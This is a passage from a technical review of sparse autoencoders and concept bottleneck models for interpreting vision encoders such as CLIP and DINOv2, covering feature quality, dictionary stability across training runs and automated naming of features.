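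Pach and colleagues checked the score with a user study, which doesn't depend on the rescaling. They showed crowdworkers two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most strongly activated one randomly chosen neuron or feature, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. However, the workers judged only how alike the images were, and Chiaburu and colleagues later found that the score didn't correlate with their own test of whether features can be explained.

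Overall similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether images share a concept. A feature for the colour yellow might respond to taxis, lemons and canaries. It would be perfectly monosemantic, but its score would be low because the images would have little similarity under DINOv2. Close-up portraits of koalas score highly because they are alike in nearly every way. The score therefore favours features for narrow categories over features for colours, textures and parts, which are also needed to describe an image briefly.

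### Whole images and patches

Most of the SAEs trained by Pach et al. and Zaigrajew et al. use one embedding per image. Search engines and classifiers built on CLIP normally use this same embedding, so features learned from it can help explain what those systems do. For instance, Zaigrajew et al. searched for images similar to a photograph of an Irish police vehicle. When they increased a feature they had named "germany", the second-closest result became a German police vehicle. In a classifier that predicted gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs, increasing the "bearded" or "glasses" feature moved the prediction towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved it towards female.

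Such an SAE can also process CLIP's text embeddings. One that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained only on captions explained 98.5% of the variance in image embeddings. But an SAE applied to a single embedding of the whole image can't show where in the image a feature applies, and small objects may hardly affect that embedding.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) also trained an SAE on patches. Their CLIP model cuts an image into 14 by 14 patches and adds one summary embedding, and the SAE encodes each of these 197 embeddings separately, using 49,152 possible features. The researchers can then shade the patches where a given feature is active. One feature marked a dog's nose, another marked yellow flowers, and a third responded to the printed word "MILK". In two pictures of hens in different styles, the same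 feature marked the hen, while other features marked what differed, such as a net.

To describe the whole image, Lim and colleagues count the patches on which each feature exceeds a small threshold, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues use each feature's maximum. If a snowfield covers 150 patches and a distant dog covers two, counting ranks "snow" far above "dog", however strongly the dog's patches respond, while the maximum can rank "dog" first. Shaded patches can also mislead, because a vision transformer exchanges information between patches in every layer, so a patch of snow can carry information about the dog beside it.

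Lim and colleagues tested whether these features matter for classification. Without further training, CLIP classified 68.3% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy fell to 64.8% when they replaced its activations near the end of the network with the SAE's reconstructions. Turning off the features most often active for a class reduced accuracy sharply, but turning off the same number of random features made little difference until the number was large.

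They then used the features to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few trainable vectors to its input and leaving its weights unchanged. On a set of flower photographs, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56% to 88% for the classes it was trained on. The most active features for each flower were almost exactly the same before and after adaptation, so most of the gain seems to come from linking existing concepts to the right class names rather than from detecting new concepts. The main exception was a set of satellite images, where about four features per class became newly prominent.

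*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses patch features to compare CLIP with DINOv2. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in their DINOv2 dictionary also responded to Brazilian pictures, but its strongest ImageNet images showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They conclude that training on captions lets CLIP group images that look different but mean the same. This is plausible, since captions name countries and accidents, but the evidence is a few examples found by hand, and a concept missing from one learned dictionary may still be present in the encoder.

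Their interventions are stronger evidence. They take the code of a patch, change one feature and rebuild the embedding. Then they add back the part of the original embedding that the SAE did not reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature differs. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they used DINOv2 and suppressed a "sand" feature on every patch of a beach scene, a program that labels each part of the image relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged. Pach and colleagues made comparable changes inside a language model that processes images.

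### When features and concepts don't line up

Klotz and colleagues list three ways in which an SAE's features can fail to match human concepts.

In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Only the two together identify a striped belly. Splitting can also divide a category into narrower ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for koalas, while a larger one has separate features for koalas in close-up and koalas in trees. Wide dictionaries encourage splitting because the extra atoms reduce the reconstruction error.

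Pach and colleagues offer evidence that their features are distinct. Among about 12,000 features, only around 0.02% of pairs shared any of their top 16 images. But this doesn't rule out splitting. ImageNet has over a thousand photographs for most of its classes, so two features could both respond to koalas and still share no top images.

In feature absorption, a general feature has gaps that more specific features fill. A "dog" feature might respond to every breed except huskies, because a "husky" feature already includes the direction for dogs. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a husky's embedding is (1, 1), where the first entry represents "dog" and the second the details of the breed. Two separate features need weights of 1 and 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2. A single husky atom pointing along the diagonal rebuilds the same embedding with one weight of 1.41, which reduces L0 to 1 and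 L1 to 1.41, so the SAE learns to leave "dog" at zero for huskies. A search for dogs then misses every husky, and someone who looks only at the top images for "dog" can't tell that they are missing. The word "park" displaced "dog" and "grass" in SpLiCE for the same reason.

Nested dictionaries should reduce absorption. If "dog" is in the first group and "husky" is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct husky images without the husky atom, so "dog" must be active for them too. In most of the comparisons by Pach and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had higher average scores than BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, though they explained slightly less of the variance. Those scores don't measure absorption directly.

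The third failure, which Klotz and colleagues call feature composition, merges concepts that occur together into one feature. If nearly every sledge in the training images stands on snow, an atom for "sledge on snow" can represent both concepts with one active feature instead of two, just as "sidewalktree" saved a word. A sledge in a museum then either activates the merged feature, which wrongly indicates snow, or activates no sledge feature. A very low K makes merging more likely, since the SAE has to represent an image with many concepts using only a few features. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that merging occurred in their TopK SAEs, where a smaller share of the most strongly active features matched a word than in the hierarchical SAE.

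The MonoSemanticity score can't detect any of these failures. Close-ups of koalas, photographs of huskies and pictures of sledges on snow each form a group of similar images, so the features that respond to them would get high scores. Finding a gap in the "dog" feature requires labelled photographs of huskies, and finding a feature that merges sledges with snow requires a picture of a sledge without snow.

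## Learning a dictionary from DINOv2: stability and shape

The image encoder DINOv2 has no matching text encoder, so SpLiCE can't decompose its embeddings into words. An SAE can still learn a dictionary from DINOv2's activations. But we can learn about DINOv2 from that dictionary only if another training run would have produced much the same atoms, since otherwise the dictionary is partly a product of the run.

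### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, differed.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the reading directions and once for the atoms. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this standard. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

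Some of the other features were readable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but a single run misses some readable ones. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of the features a model uses.

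Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. Their stability measure compares two dictionaries of n atoms each:

stability = the highest value, over all one-to-one pairings, of (1/n) Σ d_k · d′_k

Here d′_k is the partner of d_k. The atoms have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. A pairing may also reverse an atom's sign. Suppose one run learns the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The best pairing matches the identical atoms (similarity 1) and the other two (similarity 0.8), so the stability is 0.9.

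TopK SAEs with 2,000 atoms, trained on DINOv2 with four different seeds, had a stability of 0.54. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and unrelated ones replace the rest. But the average would be the same if every atom had turned by 57 degrees. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which fits Fel and colleagues' reading better, though those experiments used language models. The runs agree much more than they would by chance. By a rough calculation, two sets of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score only a little above 0.1.

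### Why there may be no single answer

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains in three steps when a sparse code has a unique solution. First, networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their inputs, but linearly mixed. Second, compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives the conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixing. Third, tests based on human behaviour check whether the result is readable.

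The first step doesn't transfer directly to DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, although related proofs cover some kinds of training without labels. The theorem that Klindt and colleagues use in the 2025 version of their paper also assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are features, whereas under superposition there are more features than dimensions.

For the second step, the number of dimensions must exceed some multiple of K log(N/K), where N is the number of concepts and K is the most that can be active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng found the same expression for a solver. With 32,000 concepts, it is about 66 if eight are active, about 400 if 64 are active, and just over 1,000 if 200 are active. DINOv2's 768 dimensions might be plenty or too few, because nobody knows how many concepts the model really activates for one patch. The K of a TopK SAE doesn't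 answer this, since the designer picks it.

This condition also assumes that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it, which requires data where the concepts appear in enough different combinations. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction-based objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Suppose every dog in the training images wears a collar and collars appear only on dogs. The direction for dogs is (1, 0), the direction for collars is (0, 1), and their strengths vary independently, so the embeddings fill the quarter of the plane between the two directions. The true atoms can reconstruct every embedding with two positive weights, but the tilted atoms (0.98, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.98) can too, as can any pair tilted further outward. The training objective of a TopK SAE that allows two active features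 therefore does not favor the true pair.

An L1 penalty does favor the true atoms, because a photograph at (1, 1) needs a total weight of 2 with them and about 2.56 with the tilted ones. This may be part of why Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable. Photographs of dogs without collars would also favor the true dictionary, because it describes them with one feature, while the tilted one needs two and so has less room for other concepts.

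Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. Learning the atoms and weights together is a non-convex problem, unlike SpLiCE's search for weights with fixed atoms, so training can settle on different solutions from different starting points. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to this. Klindt and colleagues suggest another cause, the SAE's single-layer encoder. They cite a proof that it can't recover every code that a full sparse coding search can, and experiments in which an encoder with more layers recovered codes better.

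### Atoms made from real data

Fel and colleagues' remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every atom to be a weighted average of real embeddings:

d_k = Σ w_kn x_n, with every w_kn ≥ 0 and Σ w_kn = 1

Each x_n is an embedding from the training data, and training adjusts the weights w instead of moving the atoms freely. The atoms must stay inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. In the collar example, an average of points in the quarter-plane can't have a negative entry, so the tilted atoms are impossible and only the true directions are left.

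That example is favourable. Suppose instead that the collar's strength always lies between half and twice the dog's. The most extreme embeddings then point along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Every run can find these two directions, but both mix dog and collar, so the constraint makes the result repeatable but does not guarantee that it separates the two concepts.

Storing a weight for each pair of atom and patch embedding is impractical, since ImageNet yields over 250 million patches. Fel and colleagues therefore group the embeddings into 32,000 clusters with K-means and make each atom a weighted average of the cluster centres. These averages can't reach the most extreme data points, which hurts reconstruction. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each atom and caps the correction's length. The table compares this version with other methods on DINOv2, using 2,000 atoms and codes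 that are 90% zeros. The two factorisation methods are related to the one in CRAFT, but they also work when activations are negative.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 6.7 |
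| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 5.9 |

Stability is 0.385 higher than with the TopK SAE, while the variance explained is only 0.2 percentage points lower.

All three methods with a stability above 0.9 also have a low stable rank (last column), which means that their atoms crowd around a few dominant directions. Fel and colleagues count this as a sign of useful structure, but it also makes close matches between atoms more likely by chance. Comparing the archetypal SAE's stability of 0.927 with the TopK SAE's 0.542 therefore calls for some caution, because the two have different chance baselines. In the published pseudocode, each atom also begins at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres would start from the same dictionary, which could account for some of their agreement.

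Two further tests don't depend on stability. In the first, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They gave each SAE as many features as the set had objects, then looked for the feature and threshold that best detected each object. On DINOv2, TopK features were 81% accurate and relaxed archetypal features were 94% accurate. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAE had learned rather little.

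The second test measures how closely the atoms match the directions that a trained classifier uses for its classes, where 1 is a perfect match. With 32,000 atoms on a vision transformer, the TopK SAE scored 0.29 and the loosest archetypal version scored 0.50. But with only 512 atoms on another network, ConvNeXt, the loosest version did worse than TopK.

### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used this kind of SAE to learn 32,000 atoms from DINOv2. The version they studied produces 261 embeddings for each image: 256 for patches, one summary, and four "registers", extra vectors that belong to no patch and can hold information about the whole image. With an average of eight active features per embedding, the dictionary explained over 88% of the variance.

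To find which features a task relies on, they used linear models that predict the task's output from DINOv2's embeddings. A feature's importance is its average activation multiplied by the dot product of its atom with the output's weights. For instance, a feature with an average activation of 0.02 and a dot product of 3 contributes 0.06 to the average output.

Classification drew on the widest range of features, perhaps because it has the most outputs. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The feature disappeared when Fel and colleagues masked the animal, so it wasn't just detecting background. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of negation, meaning that the image contains a rabbit but this patch does not. Although the signal comes from the rabbit,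 a heat map of the feature would make the classifier seem to rely on the surrounding grass, as the Waterbirds classifier relied on bamboo.

The masking test supports the first half of that interpretation better than the second. Since patches exchange information, every patch may carry some sign of the rabbit. The SAE allows only a few active features, so on the rabbit itself, features for ears and fur may displace this one, which would explain the gap over the animal.

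Segmentation, which labels each part of an image, used a much narrower group of features. Its 50 most important features all marked contours, such as the edges of limbs, towers or sea urchin spines. To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues removed one kind of visual cue at a time from images, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the important features changed. They found three families of features, which responded to converging perspective lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to abrupt changes in texture, though some features mixed these cues. Nobody had trained DINOv2 to judge depth, so it seems to have learned the cues from flat images alone.

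Hundreds of features were active only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, lens distortion and artistic style. A list of concepts made only from patches would leave them out. Three other features were active across the entire dataset, which makes them a poor fit for a sparse description. They indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

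Some atoms pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. SpLiCE's antonyms didn't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Because the weights can't be negative, the SAE needs two atoms to cover both ends of an axis, and a search by cosine similarity could treat those ends as unrelated.

The dictionary as a whole was also far from the ideal of nearly perpendicular atoms. Its atoms overlapped more than random directions do and were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that DINOv2's representations have more structure than sparse directions can describe. But the earlier comparison shows that the archetypal constraint itself produces crowded dictionaries, which weakens the inference. On the same model, the largest overlap between two atoms was 0.73 for a TopK SAE and 0.97 for the archetypal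 one. To attribute the pattern to DINOv2 rather than to the constraint, one would need to find it with unconstrained SAEs too.

### Curves and regions

The dictionary formula gives each concept one direction, which doesn't suit some properties, such as the way a car is facing. A car turned through a full circle ends up where it started, so the embeddings should form a closed loop rather than a line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent such a curve or surface, called a manifold. It can capture the manifold globally, with a small group of atoms whose combinations cover all of it, or locally, with many atoms that each cover a small piece.

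Four atoms, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, with at most two active features. If the angle represents a car's orientation, a car at 30 degrees gets 0.87 on "right" and 0.5 on "up", and both numbers are needed to recover the angle. Twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart can cover the circle with one active feature at a time. The error is at most about 7% of the squared length, and each feature is easy to name, for example "car seen from the front left". But the twelve features look like separate concepts, and the list doesn't show that they are neighbouring values of one property.

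Curves could also explain instability. If we rotate the four atoms by 45 degrees, they rebuild the circle just as well, but each has a similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds may find different ways of making a curved feature linear. An archetypal SAE doesn't solve this in principle, because every point on a circle is an extreme point of the data and the constraint gives no basis for choosing among them.

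*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that concepts are regions rather than directions. Each patch would be a sum of several mixtures, for instance a position among animals close to "rabbit", a position among colours close to "brown" and a position among textures close to "fluffy". Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds regions together. The difference matters for steering because a large enough push would take an embedding out of a bounded "rabbit" region, whereas pushing further along a "rabbit" direction would keep strengthening the concept.

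The way transformers work makes the proposal plausible. Each attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. This doesn't prove the proposal, because transformer layers also contain steps that aren't averages. Fel and colleagues also found that the patches of one image lie on a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after they removed information about position. That is consistent with the proposal, but curves would produce the same result.

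One reply is that SAE features already define regions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates all the examples from everything else. Several features that must all be active can enclose a region, as straight fences enclose a field. This could isolate "brown" even with other colours on every side. But the region can't have dents or holes. If a concept's examples form a ring with something else in the middle, no number of ReLU features that must all be active can isolate it, so a larger dictionary won't help. The proofs show which concepts features can isolate, not whether training will produce those features. TopK features compete with one another, so their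 regions can have more complicated shapes.

Overlapping atoms may be less of a problem than they seem. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure the interference between two atoms by multiplying their overlap by the average product of their weights. Neighbouring atoms in the set of twelve have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but if they are never active together, their interference is zero. By this measure, a crowded dictionary can describe a curve without its features interfering. The experiments used SAEs trained on a language model and on handwritten digits, so the overlaps in DINOv2's dictionary may not be equally harmless.

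*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, an SAE that selects its features using *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary SAE computes all its dot products at once. MP-SAE selects the atom that best matches the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left until it has enough features.

Matching pursuit fixes the mistake in the earlier empty-beach example, where an ordinary SAE wrongly detected a sledge because the two atoms overlapped. It selects "beach" first, with a weight of 1, and subtracts it. Nothing remains, so "sledge" gets zero. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the method can find features that no single reading direction can pick out. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that MP-SAE recovered hierarchical and nonlinear features that standard SAEs missed.

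However, matching pursuit never reconsiders a choice. With SpLiCE's example atoms, dog (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and park (0.8, 0.6), an image at (0.7, 0.7) is exactly 0.7 dog plus 0.7 grass. Matching pursuit selects park first, because its dot product with the image is 0.98, then adds a little grass to reduce the error and never selects dog. The paper warns that the greedy search can miss the best solution and that the design may work poorly for flat or categorical concepts. MP-SAE also still rebuilds embeddings by adding atoms, so it needs several to represent a circle, and a person has to recognise that they belong together.

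## Naming discovered features and predicting from them

If an SAE gives feature 3,071 a value of 0.8 on a photograph, nobody can interpret that number without knowing what the feature responds to. An SAE can easily have 8,000 features, so researchers usually use a program to name them. The program either finds the word whose embedding lies closest to the feature's atom, or passes the images that activate the feature most strongly to a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images), which writes a label. The named features can then serve as the concept layer of a concept bottleneck model, even though nobody chose the concepts in advance.

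### The nearest word to an atom

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, match atoms with words to build a classifier called DN-CBM:

1. They train an SAE with an L1 penalty on the CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a large collection of captioned images from the web. They don't use the captions. For the smallest CLIP model they tested, the SAE has 8,192 features.
2. They compute CLIP text embeddings for the 20,000 most common English words. Each feature gets the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its atom.
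3. For each classification task, they train a linear classifier on the feature values, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

If a feature responds only to snow, its atom should resemble the embedding of a picture of snow, which CLIP's training moves towards the embedding of the word "snow". SpLiCE had to centre its embeddings because of the modality gap, but naming is less sensitive to the gap because the part that all word embeddings share adds the same amount to every word's similarity with a given atom, so it doesn't affect which word is most similar.

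Rao and colleagues used the same SAE and the same names for every dataset. The table shows accuracy with a larger CLIP model, ViT-B/16.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the embedding | 80.2% | 55.1% | 83.1% |
| DN-CBM | 79.5% | 55.1% | 82.1% |
| Panousis and colleagues' switches | 79.3% | 52.6% | 80.5% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | – | 81.2% |
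| Label-free CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 77.4% |

DN-CBM performs almost as well as a classifier that uses the embedding directly. But the experiments with random words showed that a linear layer with thousands of inputs can do well whatever the inputs are called, so the names need a separate test.

Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the twelve images that most strongly activated each of 15 SAE features and 9 of CLIP's own neurons, together with the assigned names. The participants rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. The SAE features scored higher on both. Images were rated as less consistent when the similarity between atom and word was lower, and some of the features with the lowest similarity had no recognisable concept. Low similarity is therefore a useful sign that a name may be wrong or that the feature has no clear concept to name. Fifteen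 features out of 8,192 are too few to estimate how many names are right.

A stricter test of the names is to act on them. Rao and colleagues trained DN-CBM on a version of Waterbirds whose training images all show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The landbird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Going by the names alone, they deleted the five that don't refer to birds. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds on water, and fell by less than two points on the combinations seen in training. When they deleted the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 60.8%. So most of these names were good enough for a person to tell the useful features from the misleading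 ones, although "clic" has no clear meaning.

### Labels written by a multimodal model

DN-CBM needs an image encoder with a matching text encoder, which rules out DINOv2 and most classifiers trained for a special purpose. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, remove this restriction. Their system, M-CBM, comes from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan and starts from an ordinary trained classifier:

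1. They train an SAE on the classifier's activations and discard features that are rarely active and hardly affect its predictions.
2. For each remaining feature, the multimodal model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Five of these ten are random, and the other five are as similar as possible to the activating images. GPT-4.1 writes a short label, which may not be the name of a class. A program merges labels that mean nearly the same thing.
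3. GPT-4.1 then marks the labelled concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature.
4. They train a new concept layer to predict these marks, and a sparse linear classifier to predict the class from the concept scores.

De Santis and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis and train a new score to fit it, and their finished model doesn't contain the SAE. In DN-CBM, the classifier keeps using the original feature, which responds to the same things even if its name is wrong. If a feature responds to snow but GPT-4.1 labels it "white background", De Santis and colleagues' new score will follow white backgrounds, as far as GPT-4.1 marks them correctly. The score will then match its name but no longer describe the snow that the original classifier detected.

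GPT-4.1's marks are far from perfect. It receives 25 images at a time to reduce cost, and on bird attributes it agreed with human annotators 69.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 74.0% when it received one image at a time, but marking ImageNet this way would have cost $9,250 instead of $370. The human labels are noisy, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be higher than these agreement rates.

### What five concepts can do

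To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues fix the length of the explanation. Srivastava and colleagues had measured length by counting the concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. De Santis and colleagues instead count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score on a particular image, where each concept contributes the absolute value of its score times its weight. They call the average of this count over all images and classes the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC).

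For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the five largest concept contributions in M-CBM were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for a gray body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for a light gray body with black wings. The contributions total 8.52 if the other concepts added nothing. The top three make up 94% of that total and the top four 97%, so this prediction counts as using four concepts.

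An NCC of 5 is thus an average, and a single prediction can depend on more than five concepts. The average also includes the classes that the model rejects, which may need fewer or more concepts than the class it predicts. With that understood, these are the accuracies at an NCC of 5:

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, no bottleneck | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
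| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM with CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

DN-CBM reached 79.5% on ImageNet in the tests by Rao and colleagues, so the limit lowers its accuracy by about 19 points. Much of that accuracy must have come from many small contributions. The comparison with DN-CBM on birds and skin lesions favors M-CBM, because M-CBM builds on networks trained for those tasks, whereas DN-CBM has to use CLIP. Label-free CBM is a better baseline because it used the same networks as M-CBM, and M-CBM beats it by 10 to 16 points.

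De Santis and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with random phrases such as "bird pizza" in place of the labels. At an NCC of 3 to 5, M-CBM was more accurate with the real labels. At an NCC of about 10 or more, the random phrases did about as well. Even at low NCC, models with random phrases were much more accurate than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

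The same test revealed a problem in VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' own model. Its object detector searches for a phrase only in images of the classes for which a language model proposed that phrase. If a concept can be marked as present only in photographs of crows, a network that learns the concept has practically learned the class "crow", whatever the concept is called. Even with random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the original classifier's accuracy at an NCC of only 1.5. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search for every phrase in every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random phrases. A short list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean anything, unless they were labelled without using the images' classes.

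### A headline figure that needs hundreds of concepts

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) combine both naming methods in a system called PCBM-ReD. They train an SAE on the CLIP embeddings of the task's training images. A multimodal model describes the 20 images that activate each feature most strongly, without naming the class. A language model reads the 20 descriptions and proposes ten phrases for what the images have in common. It then scores each phrase from 1 to 10 for visibility and usefulness for the task, and the system keeps those that score above 6.

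From here on, PCBM-ReD resembles SpLiCE with a vocabulary made for the task. It uses only the CLIP text embeddings of the phrases and no longer the SAE's features. A greedy search picks the phrases that together best rebuild the image embeddings, skipping any phrase whose embedding is a weighted sum of those already chosen. The system then approximates each image embedding as a weighted sum of phrase embeddings, using orthogonal matching pursuit, a form of matching pursuit that recomputes all the weights after adding each phrase. It discards the residual and trains a linear classifier on the rebuilt embeddings.

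Averaged over 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings and 85.7% for LaBo. On ImageNet it reached 84.5%, slightly more than the linear classifier. But Gong and colleagues chose the number of active phrases per image by a search that starts at 650, and the embeddings have only 768 entries. With that many phrases, as with random words, the meaning hardly affects accuracy. The zero-shot results suggest that rebuilding the embeddings loses very little, since CLIP classified 72.90% of ImageNet images correctly from the original embeddings and 72.89% from the rebuilt ones. SpLiCE's short lists lowered accuracy by 19 points in Peirone and colleagues' version of that test.

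The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that a readable description is enough to classify the images. In a separate test on three datasets, Gong and colleagues varied the total number of phrases available. Accuracy almost stopped improving at 300 phrases, and they call the result with 50 reasonable. This test is more relevant to whether a readable description is enough, though 50 phrases is still a long explanation.

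A user sees only the three phrases that contribute most. In a survey, 39 volunteers rated these explanations higher than LaBo's on whether they were visible, described the image and had a clear link to the prediction. The explanations don't include phrases such as "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which LaBo gave for a foxglove. LaBo scored higher on food, probably because the multimodal model had trouble describing a cooked dish without naming it, while LaBo's language model could list the ingredients. As in the SpLiCE study, the survey used only images that the models had classified correctly.

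### Insight: features with a place and a parent

None of these three systems builds location into its concepts. *INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) computes a sparse code for every image patch and also finds relations between features, for example that "sailboat" is a kind of "ship boat".

CLIP's patch embeddings are noisy, so Insight uses CLIP-DINOiser, an existing modification of CLIP. It replaces each patch's embedding with a weighted average over all the patches in the image, giving the most weight to those that DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, would treat as similar. A patch of white sail is averaged mostly with other sail patches, which removes some of its noise. CLIP-DINOiser predicts these similarities with a small added layer, so DINO doesn't have to run. The averages stay in CLIP's space, so they can still be compared with words. Wittenmayer and colleagues then train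 a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK and 8,192 features on the patches.

To find relations, they measure how much of one feature's activity falls on patches where another feature is active too. For features j and j′, with A_ji for the value of feature j on patch i, the measure is

D = Σ A_ji (over patches where j′ is also active) / Σ A_ji (over all patches)

Suppose "sailboat" is active on only four patches in the dataset, with values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and "boat" is active on the first three. The measure from "sailboat" to "boat" is then 1.8/2.0, or 0.9. Suppose also that "boat" has a value of 0.5 on those three patches and on 17 others. Only 1.5 of its total of 10 coincides with "sailboat", so the measure from "boat" to "sailboat" is 0.15. Insight keeps links of at least 0.75, so "boat" becomes a parent of "sailboat". A feature can have several parents. A child may be a kind of its parent,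 such as "leatherback turtle", or a part of it, such as "turtle shell".

Counting patches instead of whole images keeps "field" from becoming the parent of "cow", because cows and fields often appear in the same photograph but rarely on the same patch. The measure depends on the parent being active wherever it should be. If "husky" has absorbed part of "dog", the link between them disappears, though nested dictionaries should make this rarer.

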